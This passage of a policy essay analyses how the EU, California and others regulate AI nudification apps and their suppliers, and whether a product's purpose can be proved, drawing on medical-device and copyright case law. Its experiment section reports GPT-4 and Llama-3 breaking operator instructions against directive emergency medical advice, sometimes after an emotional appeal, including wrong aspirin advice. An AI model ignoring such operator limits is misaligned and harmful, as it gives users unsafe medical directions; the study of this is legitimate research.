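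Victims do not have to wait for the final guidelines, because individuals and organisations can already complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The authorities can also take a system off the market, which may matter more than a fine to a small developer whose only product is the app. The vague standard is hardly an obstacle to acting against the most blatant products, since the purpose test covers them. Yet nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

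### Could the same test work for other harms?

Legislators already apply the safeguards test to two harms, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Much of the harm in both is in the output itself. A filter can detect a realistic nude, even if it cannot determine whether the person shown consented. Blocking such images also takes little away from a general product.

Forged identity documents might fit the test fairly well. An image filter can check for images that resemble passports, and few people need a realistic passport in someone else's name. Providers would need exceptions for film props and training border guards, much as the present ban allows medical images.

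Voice fraud is a harder case. A cloned voice that says "please call me back" could come from a criminal or from someone who has lost the ability to speak. The words are the same in both cases, so a filter on the output would miss much of the fraud. Checking that the voice's owner consented to the cloning would be a better safeguard, and legislators could require it without banning the technology.

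The safeguards test suits hiring tools badly because their purpose is to rank applicants, so refusing to do so is not a useful safeguard. Ranking applicants accurately and fairly requires suitable data, testing and human oversight. The high-risk rules already require these, and a duty to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards would be less precise. The test could have a narrower use for general assistants, which could decline to rank applicants unless their provider had met the high-risk rules.

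Adding another harm to Article 5 would also require a better procedure than the one legislators used in 2026. In its statement *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi accepts that the harms behind the new bans are severe, but objects that legislators put the bans into a law presented as technical simplification when the Act already provides for regular reviews of its list of prohibited practices. Such a review would give legislators time to ask, for each proposed harm, whether a provider can recognise the abuse and what lawful uses its safeguards would block.

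## The case for putting duties on hosts, app stores and payment services

The EU's ban on nudification apps falls mainly on their developers, who may be anonymous, live abroad and reopen under a new name after being shut down. But a site that makes money needs ordinary companies to deliver its pages, sign in its users, take card payments and show its advertisements. Those companies have known addresses and reputations to protect, so some researchers, prosecutors and politicians want to give them legal duties of their own.

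Shultz and colleagues call for due-diligence duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain-name registrars, backed by liability for "failure to prevent" abuse, following a British model. Data-protection law shows why they want this. It already forbids using people's data to make abusive images and requires foreign operators to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely enforce the second rule against anonymous or offshore operators.

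### The companies behind the ten largest sites

The best figures come from a study that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator released on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned it. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz (2026), reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

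The researchers also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from two Green politicians, gives five instead of six.

This test shows that none of the sites had a filter that blocks all requests to undress people. It cannot prove a breach, because the ban covers only identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a lawful way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

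The press release also gives the number of companies the ten sites rely on. The last column of the table shows the estimated value of each service to a site.

| Service | Sites using it | What a site would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack | All ten | Speed and protection, until it found another supplier |
| Google sign-in | Eight | A quick way for users to open an account |
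| Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut | At least five | Income from customers who pay that way |

Payment firms look like the most promising target, because a site can choose among many hosts but only a few card networks. A site could ask for cryptocurrency instead, though casual customers would probably be less willing to pay that way. Sites where the researchers did not find card payments may already manage without them.

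### What EU law requires of these companies

The AI Act requires very little of hosts, app stores and payment services. Even if an app store counts as a distributor, the Act's specific duties for distributors apply only to high-risk systems, and nudification apps are banned rather than high-risk. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, which is normally the developer's act, so a store that passes the app on afterwards is not clearly in breach. Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, which explains the ban, mentions only providers and deployers. The ban is even less likely to cover a payment firm, since it does not supply the app.

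Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material it stores for a customer as long as it does not know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor customers. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices from anyone, and a notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

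The ban strengthens such notices. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content includes information about illegal products and services, so an app store's listing for a banned app should now qualify. Before the ban, anyone complaining about a listing would have had to show that the app broke some other law.

Even so, the notice system has large gaps. It gives hosts no fixed deadline. By contrast, Shultz and colleagues point out that the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. Companies that only transmit or temporarily store data have separate, broader protection, so Cloudflare's duties depend on which of its services a site uses. Article 16 does not apply to payment or sign-in services, because they are not hosting.

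The Act's strongest duty, to assess and reduce risks such as gender-based violence, applies only to very large platforms and search engines. Shultz and colleagues found that the harmful sites are mostly small and often outside the EU. However, the duty does apply to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search, Facebook and Instagram. According to NewsIreland.EU, the European Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they are preventing the spread of nudification tools. These requests don't themselves remove any tools, but a poor answer could lead to an investigation.

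Authorities can also give orders under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, which covers AI systems. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, an authority can demand the removal of online content about it. If nobody complies, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. Authorities can use this power on the suppliers of an app whose developer has vanished, but only site by site.

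### California's thirty-day rule

California has gone further with Assembly Bill 621 (AB 621), in force since 1 January 2026. Its sponsor, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu, argues in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), that the earlier law did not apply to companies that helped such sites operate, so they could profit "with impunity". Lang and Saghafi (2026) add in *Assembly Bill 621* that these companies had successfully claimed innocence, ignorance or lack of control over the content.

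The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) deals with ignorance by means of a notice. The procedure has four steps:

1. A person shown in an image, or a public prosecutor, sends a company evidence that its services keep a "deepfake pornography service" running and that the service is breaking the law.
2. The notice names the deepfake service, describes in general terms what the company supplies and gives the sender's contact details. If the company prominently displays an address for such notices, the sender must use it.
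3. The company has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop supplying the service. A court can allow more time for a police investigation.
4. If the company fails to do so, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated the abuse or recklessly aided it.

A victim who wins can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice. A public prosecutor can obtain $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone suffered actual harm.

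The law still classifies products by purpose. It defines a deepfake pornography service as one "the primary purpose of which is to create digitized sexually explicit material". Unlike the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, this definition does not depend on what the developer writes, and stating that users must have consent is not a defense. But the supplier rule does not cover general assistants, however many abusive images people make with them, because making such images is not their primary purpose.

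Thirty days is a long time for this kind of harm, because a company could meet the deadline while a site received millions more visits. The ten sites in the December study averaged about 3.8 million visits each in October. Only victims and public prosecutors can send the notice that starts the 30-day period, so a researcher who finds such sites has to persuade a prosecutor to act. In the EU, the researcher could notify a host directly.

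Federal law may weaken the rule too. AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1705 (Bauer-Kahan and Dixon)* (2026) explains that Section 230 does not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides. An app store could argue that a claim over a listing treats it as the publisher of the developer's words. A payment firm would find that argument harder to make, because moving money is not publishing. AB 621 also protects internet service providers that merely carry traffic or give access to other people's content.

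### What went offline, and what came back

In the longest-running effort, the San Francisco City Attorney (2024) sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited sites for creating nonconsensual deepfake pornography in August 2024. The operators were in California, New Mexico, the United Kingdom and Estonia, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Ten leading sites later went offline or became inaccessible in California, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*. One operator accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000.

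That settlement came in mid-2025. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) notes that the city was pursuing similar sites with help from internet intermediaries. This supports the argument for involving suppliers, although these intermediaries seem to have helped without a specific duty to.

The results are more limited than they sound. A site blocked only in California is still available everywhere else, and the city had to add new websites and owners to its complaint. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the case had grown from the original 16 sites to the operators of 22.

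Traffic has not obviously fallen either. The city counted 200 million visits to its 16 sites in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month. The ten sites in the December 2026 study had more than 38 million visits in one month. This comparison is rough because the two lists may overlap only partly and the researchers may have counted visits differently.

In the December study, one of the ten sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. A single site is weak evidence, but its apparent closure fits the view that authorities can reach operators inside the EU and struggle to reach those outside it.

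National regulators have sometimes acted against individual operators. Italy's data-protection authority ordered one tool to stop processing Italian users' data in October 2025, according to MLex. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that Australia's online safety regulator acted against a British company behind three of the world's most popular services. Yet 14 months after the Italian order, nine of the ten leading sites were accessible in Italy.

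Search engines are slow to remove sites that authorities have closed. When Shultz and colleagues searched for politicians' names in late September 2026, results for ten of the names still included a deepfake site that authorities had seized in June. Google promised in 2024 to remove links to nudification sites on a large scale or rank them lower, but the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found Google lagging behind, the Fuller Project reports. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch study of ten nudification websites, reports that the sites were easy to find through search engines.

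App stores appeared to have done better. Offlimits found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores that were specifically aimed at making nude images, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. Eight months later, Chiu sent both companies cease-and-desist letters. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), the letters demanded the removal of eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's. Such apps may have arrived after the Dutch study, or they may already have been there under more innocent descriptions. In the second case, the stores would have been better at excluding apps advertised for making nude images than other apps that could make them.

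Advertising has followed a similar course. In June 2025 CBS News found hundreds of advertisements for nudification apps on Meta's platforms. Meta blocked some search terms and sued one provider for advertising there, but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* says the problem was "still rife" afterwards. In December 2026 Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

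A ban in a host's own rules can have little effect. Hugging Face, which lets people run small web apps called Spaces on its site, forbids non-consensual sexual images. According to The Next Web, the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited moderated their own output.

Supporters of supplier duties can fairly say that most of this record concerns voluntary promises and individual lawsuits, and that companies might try harder under a general legal duty. The same few companies also serve many of the sites, which strengthens the case for such duties. But the record suggests that a duty to remove one site after a complaint would achieve little, because other sites would take its place.

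### Who enforces the EU ban

National authorities supervise most independent wrappers, including typical nudification apps. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) explains that Germany's Federal Network Agency has been responsible for this since the summer and has received more than 40 new posts for it. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only five months before the ban. Austria had not named an authority when the ban began, according to the Green politicians' press release.

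The AI Office alone supervises AI systems that come from the same corporate group as their model, with some exceptions where a specialised authority is already responsible. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment extended this supervision to businesses in the group that use the system, while businesses outside the group remain under national supervision. The amendment also puts the Commission in charge of AI systems built into a very large platform or search engine, so that it can supervise both together.

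Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, fits this central track. Its users made about three million sexualised images of women and girls in 11 days around the start of 2026, according to an estimate cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The ban did not yet exist, but EU law already allowed regulators to order X to change the feature or switch it off, the legal scholar Guido Noto La Diega says in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*. In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over the images in November 2026, Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

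A national authority that learns of abuse on a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. That delay may be reasonable for a dispute about documentation, but users made the Grok images in less than two weeks.

Splitting supervision by who made the model has a further disadvantage for nudification apps. A national authority supervises the app, while the Commission supervises the large app store that sells it and the search engine that leads people to it. If the national authority finds that an app is banned, it may protect people fastest by telling the Commission and the store at once. Shultz and colleagues make a similar proposal for search engines, which would have to automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it.

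### Would suppliers remove too much?

A company that can be penalized for keeping a customer, but not for dropping one, has a reason to drop anyone it has doubts about. A performer who edits nude pictures of herself, or a developer who sells performers a product that requires proper consent, might lose a payment account because a compliance officer did not want to work out how their use differs from abuse. A lawful business could close if every card network dropped it, whereas losing a host would be an inconvenience.

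AB 621 limits this risk by requiring evidence about a named service and by applying only to services whose primary purpose is making sexual material. But that definition includes consensual material, and a nervous company may drop a service without convincing proof that anyone broke the law. The statute also gives the accused site no right to be heard before a supplier drops it. EU law is better because it requires hosts to give customers reasons for a removal and larger platforms to handle complaints about their decisions. A duty on payment firms should come with the same protections.

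Free speech is a related concern in the United States, where the Daily Journal reported that legal experts had warned the San Francisco case might lead to wider First Amendment challenges. Those challenges would be weaker against a rule about supplying a tool for abuse than against one about publishing pictures, but a court might not separate the two so clearly.

### Should private companies do the policing?

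TechNet, an association of technology companies, opposed AB 621 because it lets people sue any company that fails to cut off a site within 30 days of a notice. Legislators had already met some of its concerns by specifying what a notice must contain and limiting the law to ongoing services, but TechNet still objected to the bill's "core enforcement mechanism". The objection is understandable, because a company such as Cloudflare has to decide whether somebody else has broken the law before any court does.

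Supporters can reply that these companies already police their customers. App stores choose which apps to list, and Hugging Face has a rule against this kind of abuse. A legal duty would make them apply their rules more consistently, and it could give victims a remedy when they don't. I don't think this answers the whole objection, because a private rule backed by a legal penalty is closer to a government decision, and people who lose their business under it deserve more protection.

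A sensible compromise would make suppliers' duties depend on who says an app is illegal. Once a court or authority has found it illegal, suppliers should have to stop serving it quickly and would not need to judge the matter themselves. A notice from a victim or researcher should be enough by itself only in obvious cases, such as a site advertising that it undresses people in photographs. In less clear cases, the supplier could pass the notice to an authority and keep the customer's records while it waits. This would be slower, but it would prevent companies with a financial interest in the outcome from deciding doubtful cases.

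### Can a host see what its tenant is doing?

Cloud companies often argue that they rent out machines and do not know what runs on them. This is largely true, and most customers would not want a cloud company to inspect what they run. A duty to find every nudification app would require the general monitoring that the Digital Services Act forbids.

That argument applies much less to an app store, which can try the product before listing it. A payment firm cannot see the images, but it knows who receives the money and can look at the merchant's website. Different duties would therefore suit different suppliers. App stores could test photo-editing apps before listing them, and payment firms could check what a new merchant sells. Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and otherwise act only after receiving a notice.

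Testing before listing would also catch some apps with false descriptions. A developer can change an app after approval, so stores would have to test again after complaints. They would also need a lawful way to run the test. The artificial image used in the December study is one option, but a real photograph of a consenting person would be better evidence.

### The rented model and the downloaded model

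In case 2, the developer rents an image model and sells a disguised nudification app through an app store. Anyone can notify the store under the Digital Services Act, although a listing that mentions only photo editing provides less evidence than a test of the app would. The store would then have to act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. If it removed the app, the developer would lose the easiest way to reach customers but could still sell through a website.

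California's law could do more here, because its wording also seems to cover the model company. Access to a model is "a service that enables the ongoing operation" of the app, so a model company that kept providing access for 30 days after a proper notice would face the presumption, even though the company is probably outside the AI Act's ban. A prosecutor would first have to show that the app's primary purpose was sexual material, which might be hard if the app also edits holiday photographs. But the prosecutor could then stop the app by having its access to the model cut off, which would also stop every other app that uses the same developer's account.

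In case 3, the developer runs a downloaded model on rented machines. The maker of the model provides no ongoing service, so AB 621's presumption does not apply to it. The cloud company would have to close the developer's account after receiving a notice, but the developer would still have a copy of the model and could rent machines elsewhere. The next cloud company would then be entitled to its own notice and 30-day period. Identity checks would slow the developer down if cloud companies could recognise customers whom others had removed, but a shared list of banned customers would need strict limits and a way to correct mistakes.

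Payment duties look more useful in this case, because somebody has to receive the money. A developer who loses card payments may lose most of the app's income even if the app stays online. If the operator and every useful supplier are abroad, the remaining option is to block the site. British ministers plan guidance requiring internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply with rules on intimate images, according to Digital Watch. Blocking affects only one country's users, and some will get around it.

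None of these measures would affect someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer, because that person needs no app store, cloud company or payment firm. The ban doesn't cover private users either. The only remaining safeguards are the criminal law and whatever protection the model's maker built in before releasing it.

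## Can a product's real purpose be proved?

Most of the five positions rely on a product's purpose somewhere, even if only to ban products built for abuse. They disagree about what happens when a seller lies about that purpose or disclaims it. Classification by purpose still works if investigators can establish the purpose from other evidence, because a false description then gains the seller little. Otherwise, sellers in effect choose their own duties.

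Courts have dealt with this problem longest in medical-device law, where the same recorder or powder can be a medical product or an ordinary one depending on the use its maker intends.

### Three rulings on medical devices in the EU

A Dutch company, BioSemi, sold researchers a system called ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi stated on its website and in promotional material that the product was not for diagnosing or treating disease, so it did not obtain the CE mark that medical devices need. Brain Products, which sold similar equipment with the mark, argued that ActiveTwo also needed the mark because doctors could use the system for diagnosis.

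The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2012, in *Brain Products* (C-219/11). The law firm Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that a product needs no certification as a medical device if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical purposes. The Court noted that the rules refer throughout to patients, whereas ActiveTwo's intended test subjects were healthy volunteers. BioSemi's disclaimer was therefore consistent with its market.

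The ruling did not settle what happens if a manufacturer sells such a product to a hospital that wants it for patients. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested that a product clearly meant by its nature only for medical use is a medical device, whatever its manufacturer says. According to Covington, the Court did not elaborate on this. Such an exception would not cover a general language model, since the model always has other uses.

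The second case, *Snitem* (C-329/16), concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) requires the purpose defined by the manufacturer to be "specifically medical", so use in a medical setting is not enough. Software meets that condition if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of dangerous combinations or excessive doses, but not if it only stores records.

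The Court inferred the medical purpose from what the software did with patients' data. No party in *Snitem* relied on a disclaimer, so the Court did not decide whether the same function would still be a medical device if its maker denied any medical purpose. The Court also judged the software function by function, so in a product with several modules, only those that meet the definition of a medical device, or are accessories to one, need the CE mark. That approach is hard to apply to a chat assistant, which has no separate module for drug interactions because the same parameters produce all its answers.

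In July 2026 the Court added a condition in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a dispute over blank plastic wristbands for identifying patients. The manufacturer's promotional material cited statistics on medical errors and said that such wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer's own material indicates a medical use and the product can objectively perform one. The wristbands failed both tests because the Court treated the statistics as sales context and a name badge would have identified patients just as well.

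The new condition prevents a seller from bringing an ordinary product into the medical category just by describing it as medical. It does little to stop a seller from keeping a product out of the category through its description, because the authority still has to find a medical purpose in the manufacturer's material. Osborne Clarke warns, however, that removing medical language from a product that meets the definition will not take it outside the rules. This is persuasive for the prescribing software in *Snitem*, whose function has no other plausible use, but much less so for a product with many ordinary uses whose maker consistently denies the medical ones. Another law firm, Sidley, considers the judgment helpful for borderline software and AI tools. For general tools, though, the judgment mostly confirms that being capable of medical use is not enough to put a product in the medical category.

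### The American rule on objective intent

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose refers only to material that the provider supplies, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may consider much more. Under 21 CFR 801.4, set out in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a product's intended use is the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes what they say, "the design or composition of the article", and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

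When the agency last revised the rule, some commenters wanted to limit the evidence to promotional claims. FDA's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) rejects this, because manufacturers could then avoid regulation by leaving out a claim or making a false one. It cites decades of cases in which sellers tried exactly that:

- Sellers labelled synthetic cannabis as incense or potpourri and added "not for human consumption". The courts treated it as a drug.
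- A group sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, without labels. The court thought the missing labels might even strengthen the case, because the buyers needed no explanation.
- A man imported the active ingredient of a cough medicine and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died in four months, and he received a 77-month sentence.
- An importer deleted references to a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog. The FDA used the pattern of deletions as evidence of what the product was for.

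Investigators have also relied on shipping orders, private email addresses, remarks made in training sessions, and product names that sound like illegal drugs. The sellers' disclaimers carried very little weight in these cases.

But unlike general AI models, the products each had only one effect that anybody would pay for. The composition of synthetic cannabis is therefore strong evidence of the seller's intention. The FDA makes a related point about honey, which has no therapeutic effect. The seller's claims matter most in that case, because without them honey is just food. A nudification app is like synthetic cannabis. A general assistant is like neither synthetic cannabis nor honey, because it can do what a medical product does and also thousands of other things.

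Under the rule, if a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, that knowledge can help to show intent. But a company is not treated as intending a new use of an already authorised device "based solely on" knowing that health care providers use it that way. For example, learning that some doctors also use an approved heart monitor for sleep studies does not by itself make that use one the seller intends.

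The limit applies only to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or exempted, and only to use by professionals. A company whose chatbot has none of these statuses, and whose users are patients, cannot rely on it. Even then, the company's knowledge of how people use the chatbot does not by itself establish intended use, because the rule treats that knowledge only as evidence to weigh with everything else. The contrast with Europe is still sharp, since under the Commission's draft guidelines foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of the intended purpose.

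### An experiment with medical advice

Even if a disclaimer is sincere, the product may not stay within it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this on two popular models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*.

Each model was told that it was a support tool in a doctor's office and had no FDA authorisation. It could support a professional's judgement but must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency. These limits came from the FDA's 2022 guidance on when decision-support software counts as a medical device. Each model then received three requests in turn: for preventive care advice, for help in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and for help again, with an emotional appeal meant to overcome the instructions.

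The researchers ran five clinical scenarios five times each, for a total of 25 responses per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the runs with 48 examples from the FDA guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of responses that a regulator would expect from a medical device.

| Model and request | Instructions only | Instructions and 48 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, emergency | 100% | 100% |
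| Llama-3, emergency | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, emergency with appeal | 80% | 68% |
| Llama-3, emergency with appeal | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rules in their final answers about preventive care but often broke them in emergencies, where the appeal was usually unnecessary. Adding the examples did not change the overall rate in plain emergencies.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their table of selected recommendations. In that table, Llama-3's advice to bystanders for both anaphylaxis and opioid overdose is to give aspirin, which treats neither. Some of the other advice, such as starting intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician.

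In the experiment, written instructions did not keep the models to a stated purpose. This matters for a purpose test because instructions are often the main thing a wrapper developer controls. A developer could sincerely exclude diagnosis in both its terms and its instructions to the model, and still supply a product that diagnoses. The experiment does not show that either company secretly intended its model as a medical device. Even a model with no intended medical use will probably offer help when someone asks about a dying patient, and most people would want it to.

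The percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers tried just two ways of instructing the models, used 2024 versions, and did not test filters or retraining. FDA policy has also changed. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA eased enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider. Some advice that looked device-like in 2025 might now attract less regulatory attention, although an emergency tool for bystanders is a different matter from one for doctors.

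### Health chatbots in 2026

The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a harder case than a general assistant. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results and preparing for appointments. OpenAI said in its announcement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) that the FDA should disregard that statement. They argue that people will ask about a lingering cough to avoid paying for a doctor, and that a company that builds no guardrails against this has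 made a design choice.

Missing guardrails cannot prove a medical purpose by themselves, or a search engine would be a medical device too. The use of medical records is better evidence, because a design that asks for a patient's history and comments on it suggests a medical purpose in a way that a general assistant's design does not. European law might lead to a similar result, since the software in *Snitem* also used one patient's data to produce information about that patient. But under *Brain Products*, OpenAI's disclaimer would carry more weight than it does under the American rule.

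US policy also leaves plenty of room for products that avoid medical claims. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) describes a category of wellness products that are not devices because they only encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claims about disease. An FDA paper on digital mental health acknowledges that most such products are sold as wellness apps, without the agency's review or authorisation. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) rejects that distinction for chatbots that behave like therapists and argues for regulating them as medical products.

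In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper shows how the agency is thinking but proposes no change of policy. According to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency says it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. It would assess the finished product as users receive it and judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so telling someone how to adjust their insulin remains directive even if the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor". The discussion paper also suggests testing whether a product stays within its stated scope during long conversations and under pressure, roughly as Weissman and colleagues did.

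This would be a useful way to check a stated purpose, but only for a product that the FDA already treats as a device. The paper's tests would not by themselves bring a general assistant under the agency's authority. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

Companies willing to state a medical purpose have a route to market. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model. Innolitics describes the cleared function as narrow and supervised by clinicians. Classification by purpose works best for this kind of product, because the maker has said what it is for and the regulator can test whether it does that job.

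### Laws against tools made for abuse

Under medical law, some products need checking. Laws on criminal tools ban the product, so their wording has to distinguish tools meant for abuse from ordinary tools that people misuse.

The British government took this approach to AI in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. One offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes information in electronic form, so it can cover a file of trained parameters as well as a finished app. In January 2026 ministers promised a further offence of supplying tools designed to create intimate images of people without their consent.

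American states have tried different wordings. California's AB 621 refers to a service's "primary purpose". In 2025, Tennessee legislated against technology specifically designed to create child sexual abuse material with AI. A Minnesota bill from the same year avoided purpose almost entirely. It would have imposed penalties of up to $500,000 per use on whoever controls a website or app that lets people in the state "nudify" a picture.

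Two older laws help show the wording's effect. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers articles made for fraud, and the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 covers tools for breaking digital locks on films and music.

| Law or bill | Key wording | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act 2006 | "designed or adapted" for fraud | The supplier knew this, or intended the article for fraud |
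| Crime and Policing Bill | "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images | Somebody built or changed the tool for that use |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | "primarily designed" to break locks, or of little other commercial use, or marketed for it | Any one of the three |
| AB 621 | "primary purpose" | What the service is mainly for |
| Minnesota bill | Letting a user nudify an image | The product did it |

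"Designed" and "made" refer to the developer's aim. They suit a purpose-built app but not a general image model, whose developer meant it to produce pictures of every kind. "Adapted" fills part of the gap because it covers someone who retrains a general model for abuse. Retraining also leaves unusually good evidence of purpose. If a developer has retrained a model on a collection of abuse images, there is no innocent explanation for the new version, and the file's label hardly matters.

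"Primarily" requires a comparison between uses, so the law has to specify the measure. Suppose an app makes 60 holiday pictures for every 40 nudes, but nearly all its paying customers come for the nudes. Its primary purpose is holiday pictures if a court counts images, but nudes if it counts revenue. The 1998 copyright law handles this better than AB 621 because a claimant who cannot prove the developer's aim can still rely on the product's commercial use or its marketing.

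The Minnesota wording needs the least proof, because an investigator only has to try the product and record what happens. But it treats a general photo editor with one failed filter much like a site built for abuse, which is why the EU's safeguards test also covers what the provider did to prevent the result.

The outcome depends on how strong the proof must be, as well as on what must be proved. A criminal court must be sure of the defendant's guilt, whereas a civil claimant normally has to show only that their case is more likely than not to be true. A developer who consistently describes a product as a "photo editor" may create enough doubt to avoid a criminal conviction and still lose a civil claim on the same facts.

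### From video recorders to internet providers

American judges have spent four decades on the similar copyright question of when the supplier of a tool is responsible for what its customers copy.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a television programme to watch later was such a use. Sony must have known that some customers would infringe copyright, but this general knowledge did not make it liable.

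That rule alone would protect suppliers of almost any general AI model, and of many abusive products with a plausible second use, from liability. Sellers of file-sharing software tried to exploit this. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company that distributes a tool with the object of promoting infringement is liable for its users' resulting infringement, even if the tool also has lawful uses.

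The evidence in *Grokster* is a good model for proving a disguised purpose. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music. They earned money from advertising, so more use meant more revenue, and most of the use was infringing. They had also not tried to develop filters. The Court allowed the missing filters to support the other evidence, but said that a court could not infer intent from a failure to prevent infringement alone.

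In the most recent case, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies a billion dollars in 2019. An appeals court later set aside the sum but still held Cox responsible for contributing to the piracy. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that a claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are pirating music is not enough.

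This test is stricter than the FDA's rule, which lets a company's knowledge of actual use count towards intent. The stricter test would protect most companies that supply a general model, even after they receive complaints. But *Cox* interprets copyright law and does not prevent a legislature from basing duties on what a company knows, as California did with AB 621's notice procedure.

### How nudification apps describe themselves

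Many nudification products are open about their purpose. The complaint that San Francisco's City Attorney filed in 2024 quoted a site that told men they could get a woman's nudes without wasting time on dates. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudification websites and found that most were explicitly aimed at undressing women. Under a purpose test, a screenshot of such a site is enough to prove what it is for, whatever its terms say about consent.

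Providers disguise a product's purpose more often when somebody reviews the product first. When Meta sued one provider in 2025, it said some advertisers used harmless pictures to get past its nudity detection, and others quickly created new web addresses after it blocked the old ones. App stores have the same difficulty with apps whose listings never mention nudity.

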